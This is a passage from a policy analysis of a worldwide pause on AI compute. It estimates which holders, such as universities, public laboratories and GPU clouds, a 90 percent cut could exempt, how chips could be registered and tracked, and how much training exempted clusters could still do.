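| US remote-access rule | 12 million TPP for customers from China and other embargoed places | 760 | In force |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100e | 16 | Proposal by a research institute |

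Two servers with eight H100s each would reach MIRI's threshold of 16 H100 equivalents (H100e), and so would one server with eight Blackwells, which is worth about 20 H100e. Few individuals would reach it. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so matching 16 H100s would take about 50 to 160 home computers.

A company server room with 32 H100s draws about a tenth of the power that the EU's threshold requires, but has twice as many chips as the threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. If 10,000 companies had such rooms, the treaty would cover 10,000 more sites, which together would hold well under half as much compute as CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. An authority would have to do far more work to find each of these chips than to find each of CoreWeave's.

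MIRI's draft would go beyond a list and move all clusters above a small size, and most other AI chips, into monitored facilities. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how other countries could check this. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. For smaller ones, each country would collect its own chips while an international agency oversaw the process. The plan therefore still depends on national governments to find the small holders from the sales records, leases and registers they have.

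### Cloud companies as record keepers

Governments could also get information from the companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies should keep records of their customers, verify who they are and what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks and airlines already do similar work for governments. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers' documents and can refuse to let them board.

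A cloud company already has a customer's billing details and basic data on how its chips are working. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use these to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate how much compute the customer has used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to check finer details, such as what data a model was trained on. A pause that cuts the supply of compute would require only the number of chips, their locations and the names of the people who can switch them off, all of which the cloud company has.

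CoreWeave and the next 15 GPU clouds may have owned nearly half of the mid-tier at the end of 2025, so a few companies could report on a large part of it. Their reports would also show which chips hyperscalers and frontier labs rent, which a list of owners leaves out. A regulator could then exempt the chips CoreWeave rents to small firms while stopping the use of those it rents to OpenAI.

Microsoft in turn rents some of these chips to others, so the regulator would still have to ask Microsoft whose work was running on them. Rental marketplaces pose the same problem.

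The larger gap is owners who don't rent out their chips. Companies with their own clusters, laboratories and universities together had perhaps a quarter of the mid-tier's compute, and no cloud company has records of it. Heim and colleagues address part of this gap by also counting companies that supply computing power to their own staff as providers, so an AI developer couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But such a company would be reporting on itself, without an independent check. Their proposal also concentrates on providers large enough for frontier AI, which keeps the burden low but leaves out most small clusters. A register of owners or landlords is the only one of these tools that would work for those clusters.

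Cloud reporting also needs many countries to take part, because customers can move to places with weaker rules. The United States began building such a system under a 2023 executive order that called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule bring back a narrower version aimed at companies from embargoed countries.

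### Privacy and trade secrets

Many data center operators regard their power use and other site data as trade secrets. A competitor who knew a cloud company's annual power use could estimate how fast it was growing and perhaps what it paid for electricity. The Green Web Foundation reports that operators' objections led to a compromise in EU law that lets them keep trade secrets from the public but still requires them to send the data to the authorities. National governments can see every entry from their own country, the Commission can see all entries, and the public can see only totals.

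That would be enough for a government to find its own data centers, but the register is hard for anyone else to check. The researchers from EY and Borderstep had to sign a declaration of confidentiality, and even they saw only which country each site was in, so they couldn't have compared an entry with a building permit or a satellite image. In a worldwide pause, governments would want to check each other's lists, and they would have little reason to trust a secret national register. A reasonable compromise would be to let international inspectors see the entries without publishing them.

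The claim of commercial harm is also weaker for companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale, which already disclose their capacity to investors. It is more convincing for a trading firm or drug maker, because competitors could infer the company's plans from its computing capacity.

Cloud customers also worry that reporting would expose their work. Heim and colleagues answer that cloud companies can do most of what the researchers propose without reading a customer's code or data. They also hope that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden from the cloud company while the chips process it, will eventually let customers prove more about their work without revealing it. Billing records alone can still be sensitive. If a small AI company suddenly rents ten times as many chips, anyone who sees the record can guess that it is training a new model. Enforcing a pause requires knowing only who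 controls the chips and where they are, so the register could leave out how customers use them, unless the exemption depends on use.

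## Which holders a 90 percent cut could leave out

If some holders keep running during a pause, the others have to cut more deeply to make up for it. Let *e* be the exempt share, the fraction of the world's AI compute that a pause leaves running in exempt hands, and *f* the fraction by which everyone else cuts. Then:

total cut = (1 − *e*) × *f*

A total cut of 90 percent requires *f* = 0.9 / (1 − *e*), and a cut of 99 percent requires *f* = 0.99 / (1 − *e*).

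| Exempt share | Everyone else's cut, for 90% in total | Everyone else's cut, for 99% in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 100% |
| 3% | 92.8% | impossible |
| 5% | 94.7% | impossible |
| 10% | 100% | impossible |

A 90 percent cut can exempt holders of 10 percent of the world's AI compute only if every other AI chip is turned off. The practical limit is lower, because some of those chips will have to stay on. If the non-exempt holders can turn off only 95 percent of their compute, the exempt share can be at most 1 − 0.90/0.95, or 5.3 percent.

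### Where the allowance runs out

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 90 percent cut would have left 2 million running. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the total to the five hyperscalers. Turning off everything they own would leave another 19 percentage points to cut. Turning off China's legally bought and domestic chips, the chips smuggled there and xAI's data centers would cover about 11. The other 8 would have to come from the mid-tier, which owned about 18 percent of the total. CoreWeave could cover a little over 4 of those 8 points, so smaller holders would have to turn off about another 750,000 H100e.

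Each row of the table adds a group to the ones above it. The middle estimates use the midpoint of each group's range, except for companies (half a million H100e) and the 15 clouds (their upper limit).

| Exempt holders, end of 2025 | Added, million H100e | Exempt share, middle estimate | Range | Everyone else's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University clusters | 0.05–0.2 | 0.6% | 0.3–1.0% | 90.6% |
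| + national laboratories and public supercomputers | 0.18–0.3 | 1.8% | 1.2–2.5% | 91.7% |
| + companies with their own clusters | 0.25–1.0 | 4.3% | 2.4–7.5% | 94.1% |
| + the next 15 US and European GPU clouds after CoreWeave | up to 0.85 | 8.6% | up to 12% | 98.5% |
| + all other small GPU clouds | about 1.0 | 14% | 9–16% | impossible |
| + CoreWeave | 0.85 | 18% | 13–20% | impossible |

A 90 percent cut could leave out the universities, public laboratories and companies that use their own chips. Even at the top of their range, they would take up 7.5 percent of all computing power, which is within the 10 percent that would remain, although everyone else would then have to cut by 97.3 percent. There would not be room for all the GPU clouds as well. Exempting the next 15 after CoreWeave would leave only about 280,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what the remaining small clouds own. A government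 could exempt CoreWeave instead of those 15, since the upper estimate is about 850,000 H100e both for CoreWeave and for the 15 combined, but exempting both would bring the total to 13 percent.

The low end of the range for all small clouds, 9 percent of the world's compute, would fit within the 10 percent left by the cut only if somebody also found and turned off the chips smuggled to China. That low end assumes that smugglers took 1.6 million H100e, the highest figure in Epoch AI's range, which would be another 8 percent of the world's compute.

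A 99 percent cut would have left 200,000 H100e. University clusters might barely have fit within that total, but El Capitan and the other public supercomputers would not have.

### Chips that stay on without permission

Chips that nobody finds also use up the allowance. If their share of the world's compute is *u*, then *e* and *u* together can't exceed 10 percent. At the end of 2025, at least 1.6 million H100e, or 8 percent, belonged to mid-tier owners not named in any public estimate. Smuggled chips add another 3.3 percent, according to the median estimate. An authority with only public information could therefore miss the 90 percent target even if it exempted no one.

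Sales records would help a lot. If three sellers in a row each lost track of a tenth of their chips, a government could still trace 73 percent of those 1.6 million H100e. It would miss 2.2 percent of the world's compute. Together with the smuggled chips, 5.5 percent would be running undetected, leaving 4.5 percent for deliberate exemptions under a 90 percent cut. That would just cover the 4.3 percent that the universities, laboratories and companies in the table need, but everyone else would have to turn off 99.8 percent of their chips. Some of the untraced chips surely belong to those same companies, which would lower that figure, but only to 97.5 percent even if all of them did.

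Even an ambitious tracking system would probably miss some chips. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI scenarios, has proposed Plan A, a US-Chinese agreement that would keep AI chips in audited sites. The plan aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5 percent is more than the 1 percent that a 99 percent cut allows.

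Countries outside the agreement draw on the same allowance. Buterin wanted to avoid coercing small countries, but the allowance is too small to leave out a big one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so China could use the whole allowance if it stayed out. *Weekly*, a newsletter post, quotes a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, which is 5.8 percent of the world total. If that figure leaves out smuggled chips, including them raises the share to about 9 percent, so the two sources roughly agree.

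The United States and China couldn't reach 90 percent alone either. Turning off every AI chip in both countries would cut the total by 82 percent. They would need other governments to join, or the US government would have to order American companies to shut down their data centers abroad. Pilz and colleagues put the two countries' combined share higher, at 90 percent, but their dataset covers only large machines and ends in early 2025.

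Hospitals and emergency services would also have a strong claim to an exemption. A hospital that owns its chips is already counted among the companies in the table, but one that rents from Microsoft needs part of a Microsoft data center to stay on. Reserving 1 percent of the world's compute for such services would have taken 200,000 H100e, equal to the top of the range for all university clusters. Governments might also have to offer compute to get other countries to join. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, notes that the plan would give middle powers a share of compute as a condition of joining.

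### Exempting owners

The simplest exemption is a list of owners. This works well for universities and public laboratories, which mostly use what they own, but not for GPU clouds, because it would also spare their largest tenants. At the end of 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI were using 600,000 to 700,000 of CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e. Exempting CoreWeave would have spared 3 to 3.5 percent of the world's compute for those two companies and only about 1 percent for CoreWeave's other customers.

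The problem has grown since. OpenAI probably now rents computing power equivalent to about 350,000 H100 GPUs from CoreWeave, nearly as much as all universities and public laboratories owned at the end of 2025.

An exemption for GPU clouds would also attract frontier labs as customers. During a pause, exempt clouds would have almost the only AI chips for rent, and start-ups and university departments would struggle to outbid the labs for them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

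Large companies could also change who legally owns their chips. Epoch AI notes that outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center. Such projects often use a company set up for the purpose. If the rule were based only on legal ownership, a hyperscaler could move chips into a new "small" company and rent them back. Basing the rule on who controls the chips, and fixing the list on a date before anyone announces the pause, would prevent most of this.

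A narrower rule could exempt GPU clouds only for the machines that independent customers use. That would stop labs from benefiting by renting, but the exemption would still be too large for a 90 percent cut. Even without the chips that hyperscalers and labs were known or likely to be renting, the mid-tier had 13 to 15 percent of the world's compute. Exempting only owners that use their own chips would reduce the share to about 4 percent. Under that rule, though, small firms that rent would lose their compute, while similar firms that had bought a few servers would keep theirs.

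### Exempting small clusters

A size limit removes the need to decide which institutions deserve an exemption. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100e. According to its notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, this allows small experiments but makes prohibited training impractical. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which the treaty prohibits training.

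The notes also judge how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. Dividing 2 million H100e, the allowance at the end of 2025, by each size shows how many such clusters could have stayed on:

| Cluster size (H100e) | How hard it is to find, according to the notes | Number that would use up the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 20 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 200 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 2,000 |
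| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 20,000 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 125,000 |

A limit of 10,000 H100e would exempt nearly every university and most company clusters, but would stop El Capitan and Tesla's two clusters. According to the notes, this is also about the smallest size of cluster that intelligence services could probably locate without help from domestic authorities. It is unknown whether the limit would achieve a 90 percent cut, because public databases give the locations of only a minority of the world's chips.

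A limit on each cluster would also leave out parts of large companies. In August 2026, Nscale had about 12,800 GPUs at Sines and 12,200 at four other sites. Even if all the GPUs at those four sites were Blackwells, they would average no more than 7,600 H100e per site. Under a limit of 10,000 H100e, Sines would have to shut down, but a typical Nscale site could keep running. A hyperscaler's small sites could also keep running, and an owner could split a cluster of 18,000 in two to stay under the limit. A second limit on each owner's total would address both problems, but officials would then have to know who owns each cluster.

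The notes suggest that authorities could start with the largest data centers, taking 10 days to centralize and declare all those above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A pause could follow the same order and stop once it reached the 90 percent cut, leaving out anything smaller. MIRI worries that the delay would give states more time to hide chips. The notes compare this approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

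### Exempting uses

Exempting universities is appealing partly because of the work they do, such as climate research or drug discovery. A pause could try to exempt that work directly, wherever it runs.

A 90 percent cut would also have to stop a lot of ordinary work. The five largest frontier labs used 38 to 51 percent of running compute at the end of 2025, so shutting them down would get the world about halfway to that cut. The rest of the compute was used for work that included recommendation systems, image generation, robotics, biology and smaller developers' models. Meta alone owned roughly 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of Meta's compute was used to choose posts and ads in mid-2025. Exempting that one harmless use would use about 5 percent of the world's compute, half of what the cut would leave running.

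Checking what a chip is doing is also difficult. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that no known technical method can single out only the excessively risky uses while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all the others. Its author, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for one, though this is still one expert's judgment. The lack of such a method matters less for holders that would give up some privacy to keep their chips running. A national laboratory that already runs a fixed list of approved projects could let inspectors see the list and the programs, which would be harder for a cloud with thousands of customers.

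MIRI's treaty takes this second approach. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, if inspectors confirmed that they were used only for non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. Smaller owners might have to move their chips to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, which would let a university keep its chips and continue its research.

### The all-or-nothing signature

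None of these exemptions works with Buterin's more advanced design, because the weekly signatures from the three international bodies would be the same for every machine. The bodies could not sign for a university's H100s without also signing for OpenAI's.

Buterin suggests a way to stop the bodies from secretly helping a favored user. The chip could require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true) that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that anyone can read. The chip would then reject a signature given privately to one army or company until the bodies published it for everyone.

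Hardware with the module can't compute at all without a signature, so the total cut equals the share of the world's compute that carries the module. A 90 percent cut therefore requires at least 90 percent coverage. A university could keep computing only on hardware without the module, such as consumer graphics cards, data-center chips too old to have it, and possibly ordinary processors.

The older chips would be a large group at first. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data show that total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. If every new chip had the module from some date onward and owners scrapped nothing, the older chips' share would fall like this:

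| Years after the module becomes standard | Older chips' share at 2.6-fold growth | Older chips' share at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% |

The signatures alone couldn't produce a 90 percent cut until about two to two and a half years after the module became standard. A 99 percent cut would take four to five years. Retiring old chips or retrofitting them with the module would shorten the wait. MIRI's notes estimate that developing a secure retrofitting mechanism would take two to five years, and that the retrofitting could then take one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips.

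This exemption isn't specific to small holders, since hyperscalers own most of the older chips too. A government could combine the two methods, using the signatures for new chips and a legal order for the hyperscalers' old ones, while leaving the mid-tier's old chips alone. If the mid-tier owned 18 percent of the world's compute when the module became standard, its older chips would make up about 7 percent a year later and under 3 percent after two years, which would fit within the 10 percent left after the cut. But universities would lose the use of every machine they had bought after the module became standard, and old chips without it would become very valuable to anyone who wanted to keep training through a pause.

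The cut could also limit how long every covered machine runs, instead of leaving out some holders. If the three bodies signed for only one week in ten, each machine would run a tenth of the time, an average cut of 90 percent. Universities would keep a tenth of their computing, but so would frontier labs. Buterin doesn't propose this, although his design would permit it.

A legal shutdown has no such restriction. An order can name the holders it covers, and Buterin considers this a drawback because he expects governments to exempt their militaries and the companies that work closely with them. That could easily happen in the mid-tier. A rule that exempted "national laboratories" for the sake of science would also exempt El Capitan, the largest public machine by AI compute, which belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory and exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

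Plan A would give governments more choice than Buterin's signatures do. The essay defending it says that buyers and data centers would have to register, and that either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips in a data center at any time. Governments could presumably stop some sites and spare others, which would let them exempt universities but also grant the exemptions that Buterin fears.

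### Ninety percent of what?

Buterin's phrase "worldwide available compute" doesn't specify which hardware counts toward the total to be cut by 90 percent. Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100e excludes consumer hardware, and a 90 percent cut would leave 2 million H100e. Even if it takes ten PCs to match one H100, as MIRI's estimate allows, 20 million PCs would equal that entire allowance, and there are far more home computers than that. If they counted toward the total, they could use up the allowance before any institution got an exemption, so the target makes sense only as a share of data-center AI chips.

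The date matters just as much. Buyers had acquired about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025. Growth of 2.6-fold gives about 42 million a year later, close to the 40 million that Nvidia's sales imply for November 2026. A pause that began now could leave very different amounts running:

| Starting total | Compute left after a 90% cut | Share of the November 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running at the end of 2025 (16 million H100e) | 1.6 million H100e | 4% |
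| Chips sold by the end of 2025 (20 million) | 2 million H100e | 5% |
| Chips sold by November 2026 (40 million) | 4 million H100e | 10% |

Universities, public laboratories and companies with their own clusters now have roughly 1.3 to 1.7 million H100e. That fits easily within the largest of the three allowances but might exceed the smallest. The mid-tier as a whole exceeds all three. Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscale group bought about 6 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, so the mid-tier could now own up to 24 percent of the world's compute.

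New deliveries during the pause would also change the result. Suppose the exempt holders start with 4.3 percent of the world's compute and keep growing 2.6-fold a year. They would reach 10 percent of the starting total after about ten months, before the end of the one-to-two-year pause Buterin wants. Governments would have to stop deliveries to exempt holders or give each one a fixed cap.

Chips for everyone else would have to remain uninstalled. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That equals the entire allowance based on the end of 2025.

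Governments could instead measure the cut against the compute that would have existed without a pause. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world could then meet a 90 percent target while running 26 percent of its starting compute after one year and 68 percent after two. Growth may be slowing, which would lower these percentages, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence for a slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

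Countries would fight over the date because it determines how much each of them gets. Plan A's national caps on robots and computing raise a similar problem. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan, predicts that these caps will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would shrink China's lead, presumably in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has.

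Institutions would have the same argument. The Texas Advanced Computing Center opened its Horizon supercomputer in 2026, so if an exemption covered only what each university had at the end of 2025, the center could keep its 1,500 or so older GPUs running but would have to turn off Horizon's 4,000 Blackwells. Exempting whatever a university owned on the day the pause began would give every university that expected a pause a reason to buy chips beforehand.

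## What exempted machines could do during a pause

The universities, public laboratories and companies that a 90 percent cut could exempt had about 860,000 H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI was probably using about as much for research and training alone, since it had 1.74 million H100e and Epoch AI thinks it split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between that work and serving users. But the exempt machines belong to many owners, few of whom are trying to build a frontier model. The danger depends on how much of this compute one developer could put into a single model.

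### Training times for three sizes of cluster

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For a large run, 40 percent is a reasonable assumption, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit form. In a year, which has about 31.5 million seconds, 10,000 of them would perform

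10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 = about 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations

Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, an article translated from the New York Times, puts the training of GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, at nearly 10²⁷. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶.

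| Training run | Operations | 1,000 H100s (university cluster) | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s (neocloud site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | 79 years | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |

Training in 8-bit form could roughly halve these times.

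A university with 1,000 H100s could not come near the frontier during a two-year pause. In nine or ten months it could perform 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates it took to train Llama 3 70B. A GPU cloud site with 100,000 H100s could repeat the GPT-6 Astra training run within a year, so exempting even one such site would seriously weaken a pause.

Clusters of around 10,000 H100e are difficult to decide whether to exempt. The Horizon supercomputer in Texas, which is about that size, could match the training compute of most of this year's Claude models in under ten months. El Capitan could do it in a little over two months if AI software ran as efficiently on its AMD chips as on Horizon's chips. Tesla's Cortex 2, with about 130,000 H100e, could finish a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in seven or eight months. A rule that exempts every company that uses its own chips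 would exempt Tesla, so the rule would also need a size limit.

McCandlish's disclosure also affects how low that limit should be. backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong. Plan A, the proposed US-Chinese agreement, would publish advances in training methods because authorities would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, many more clusters could exploit those advances.

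Vladimir Nesov, another user of the site, objected that "most" Claude models need not include the largest. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. If he is right, a 10,000-chip cluster could now do the training in 9.5 months instead of 2.4 years. Similar improvements during a pause could mean that a compute limit that looks safe on the first day is too high by the second year. Nesov thinks agreements could still work if the more dangerous capabilities take more than 10²⁶ operations.

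### The cost of getting a run right

The table covers only the final training run, but a developer normally uses far more computing power to work out what to run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for models it released. At that ratio, developing a model with a final run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁷ operations in total, or nearly eight years on 10,000 H100s.

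Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what worked could replicate a model for a fraction of the original cost. The operator of an exempt cluster would therefore find it much easier to reproduce a model from before the pause than to build a better one, particularly if it hired people from the lab that made the original.

A year is also a long time for one training run. Normally, a developer that waits can start later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI uses this trade-off to estimate the longest run worth doing. If owners can't get newer chips during a pause, they have less reason to wait. They would also fall behind the frontier more slowly. A cluster of fixed size normally falls behind fast, because the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

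### Combining separate clusters

Together, the 860,000 exempt H100e could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for more than ten training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra. But the owners would first have to combine many separate clusters.

The usual way to spread a run over several clusters is data parallelism. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the clusters regularly merge their changes. The merging is the slow part. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give an example in which a cluster needs 4 seconds to process a batch of data and 60 seconds to exchange results over the public internet. If it does this after every batch, it computes for only 4 seconds out of every 64:

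4 ÷ (4 + 60) = 6.25%

Newer methods such as DiLoCo let the copies train separately for much longer. One procedure updates each copy locally, and a second merges them at long intervals without letting them drift too far apart. With an exchange after every 500 batches, the same cluster computes for

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 60) = 97%

of the time. If this worked equally well at the largest scale, ten clusters of 10,000 H100s could complete a run the size of GPT-6 Astra in just under ten months, almost as fast as a single site.

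Nobody had shown that in 2025. Start-ups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using GPUs on different continents, but these models scored lower on benchmarks than others of the same size. Kryś and colleagues thought the lower scores might reflect how early the work was, since the start-ups were mainly trying to prove that such training was possible. They also cited research in which these training methods became more effective as models grew. Large companies had already trained single models across several data centers, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, but they can pay for much faster connections than a group of universities has.

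Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, is easier to spread across clusters. The model may make a thousand attempts for every update to its parameters. Small clusters could generate the attempts and send back only the text and scores, while one larger cluster updated the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to write code and solve science problems, and warns that a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text before this stage, would miss those gains.

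Kryś and colleagues conclude that the new methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. They expected hyperscalers to stay ahead because they could adopt the same methods and had far more GPUs. That is less reassuring during a pause, when the hyperscalers' chips are off and the exempt clusters are the largest ones running. They also conclude that such training is harder to detect and shut down, and a pause doesn't weaken that conclusion.

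They warn in particular about "compute structuring", which means splitting one run into pieces that each stay below a legal threshold. Inspectors could look for clusters that regularly exchange large amounts of data. But in one run across the internet, the GPUs synchronized only every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching institutions than anonymous volunteers. Ten universities could hardly share a ten-month training run without many employees knowing, and each would risk losing its exemption. An exemption should therefore explicitly forbid joint training, as well as limit each owner's total.

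The hardest case is a peer-to-peer network that anyone can join and that has no operator for an authority to send orders to. In 2025 no training network was fully decentralized in this way, but some developers were aiming to build one.

### Models that already exist

The owner of an exempt machine could run a capable AI without training one. Some developers publish their models' weights (also called parameters), and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The best of these open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Developers can't recall the copies, so they would keep working on exempt machines during a pause.

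Running one copy of a model does not take much hardware. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Two servers with eight H100s apiece have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so even a cluster at MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100e could run it. An owner of 10,000 H100s could run 625 copies, each handling many requests at once. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple M3 Ultra desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can also run the model, presumably in compressed form.

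Running a model on a large scale still takes expensive clusters, so a pause would reduce large-scale use even if people kept their copies of the model. If the threat were a huge number of AI agents working at once, removing 90 percent of the chips would help directly. It would do little to stop a criminal who needed one copy for advice on a cyberattack, because the criminal could use a desktop computer. Exempting universities would hardly change that risk.

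Exempt owners can also start with a finished open-weight model and improve it with reinforcement learning, which avoids most of the operations in the table. It is unclear how much a 10,000-chip cluster could improve a model this way in a year, but this is a more plausible route to a stronger model than training one from scratch.

### How much research would slow down

Researchers test new training methods on small models first. An experiment a thousandth the size of the GPT-6 Astra run takes 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 29 days and 10,000 H100s in about three. Researchers could therefore use exempt clusters to continue algorithmic research, the search for methods that get more capability from the same compute.

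Algorithm research on exempted machines would weaken a pause considerably if most AI progress comes from such research. McCandlish says that many recent gains have come from better algorithms as well as more compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent for algorithms' share of overall progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of that speedup, so algorithms aren't necessarily improving seven times as fast.

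Making models larger has also, by itself, improved them less than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models. Some observers suspect that it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements.

But algorithmic research also uses a lot of compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research as on its final training runs, which suggests that a few small tests are not enough. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that such experiments are essential before a lab commits to a large run. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and during a pause an exempt researcher might have no way to find out.

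Researchers' need for compute to run experiments is another reason to expect a slowdown. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineering at the leading labs 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because of this need. Better AI assistants on exempt machines would face the same limit, with much less compute available.

China is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because its labs have stayed close to the frontier with a much smaller share of the world's chips. This suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't stop research. Anthropic argues that the shortage does hold Chinese labs back, and that they keep up by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.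 But if Anthropic is right, exempt researchers would do worse in a pause than Chinese labs do today, because the newest closed models would be mostly offline and researchers would have fewer outputs to train on.

Research would probably slow a great deal without stopping. Nobody has measured how much it would slow, which matters more for long pauses than for short ones. If better methods still cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years, which 10,000 H100s could manage. If the pause slowed progress so that the compute needed fell only 1.5-fold a year, the same model would still take about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations after two years, or three and a half years of training on that cluster.

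### Rents and displaced customers

A pause would also make exempt chips far more valuable, which gives their owners a reason to let others use them. CoreWeave's recent prices show the effect on a small scale. The two increases that its managers reported for the third quarter of 2026 multiply to

1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375

or 37.5 percent in one quarter, even though CoreWeave was adding capacity. Global Data Center Hub reports that it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, over $3 billion of which related to machines already running. The newsletter expects scarcity prices to end when supply catches up. During a pause, supply could not catch up.

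The displaced customers would be very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, several times the 4.3 percent that universities, laboratories and companies with their own clusters would keep. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Spread over all 860,000 exempt H100e, that budget would pay

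$40 billion ÷ (860,000 × 8,760 hours) = about $5.30 per H100e-hour

A university with 1,000 H100s would earn $17.5 million a year by renting them out full-time at $2 an hour each, or $46 million at $5.30. Anthropic couldn't keep spending at its present rate for long in a pause, because it would have lost the chips it uses to run models for revenue. It could still outbid a biology department for the few chips available, because it would use them for its best-paying customers first.

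If owners of exempt machines could rent them out, compute would tend to move from science to the labs that the pause was meant to stop. Owners who profited from the shortage would also have a reason to lobby for a longer pause. A ban on renting would have to cover less obvious arrangements, such as a lab sponsoring a university project in exchange for the resulting model. Higher compute prices would also encourage theft, smuggling and hacking, so exempt sites would need better security than most universities have now.

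### The case for sparing research

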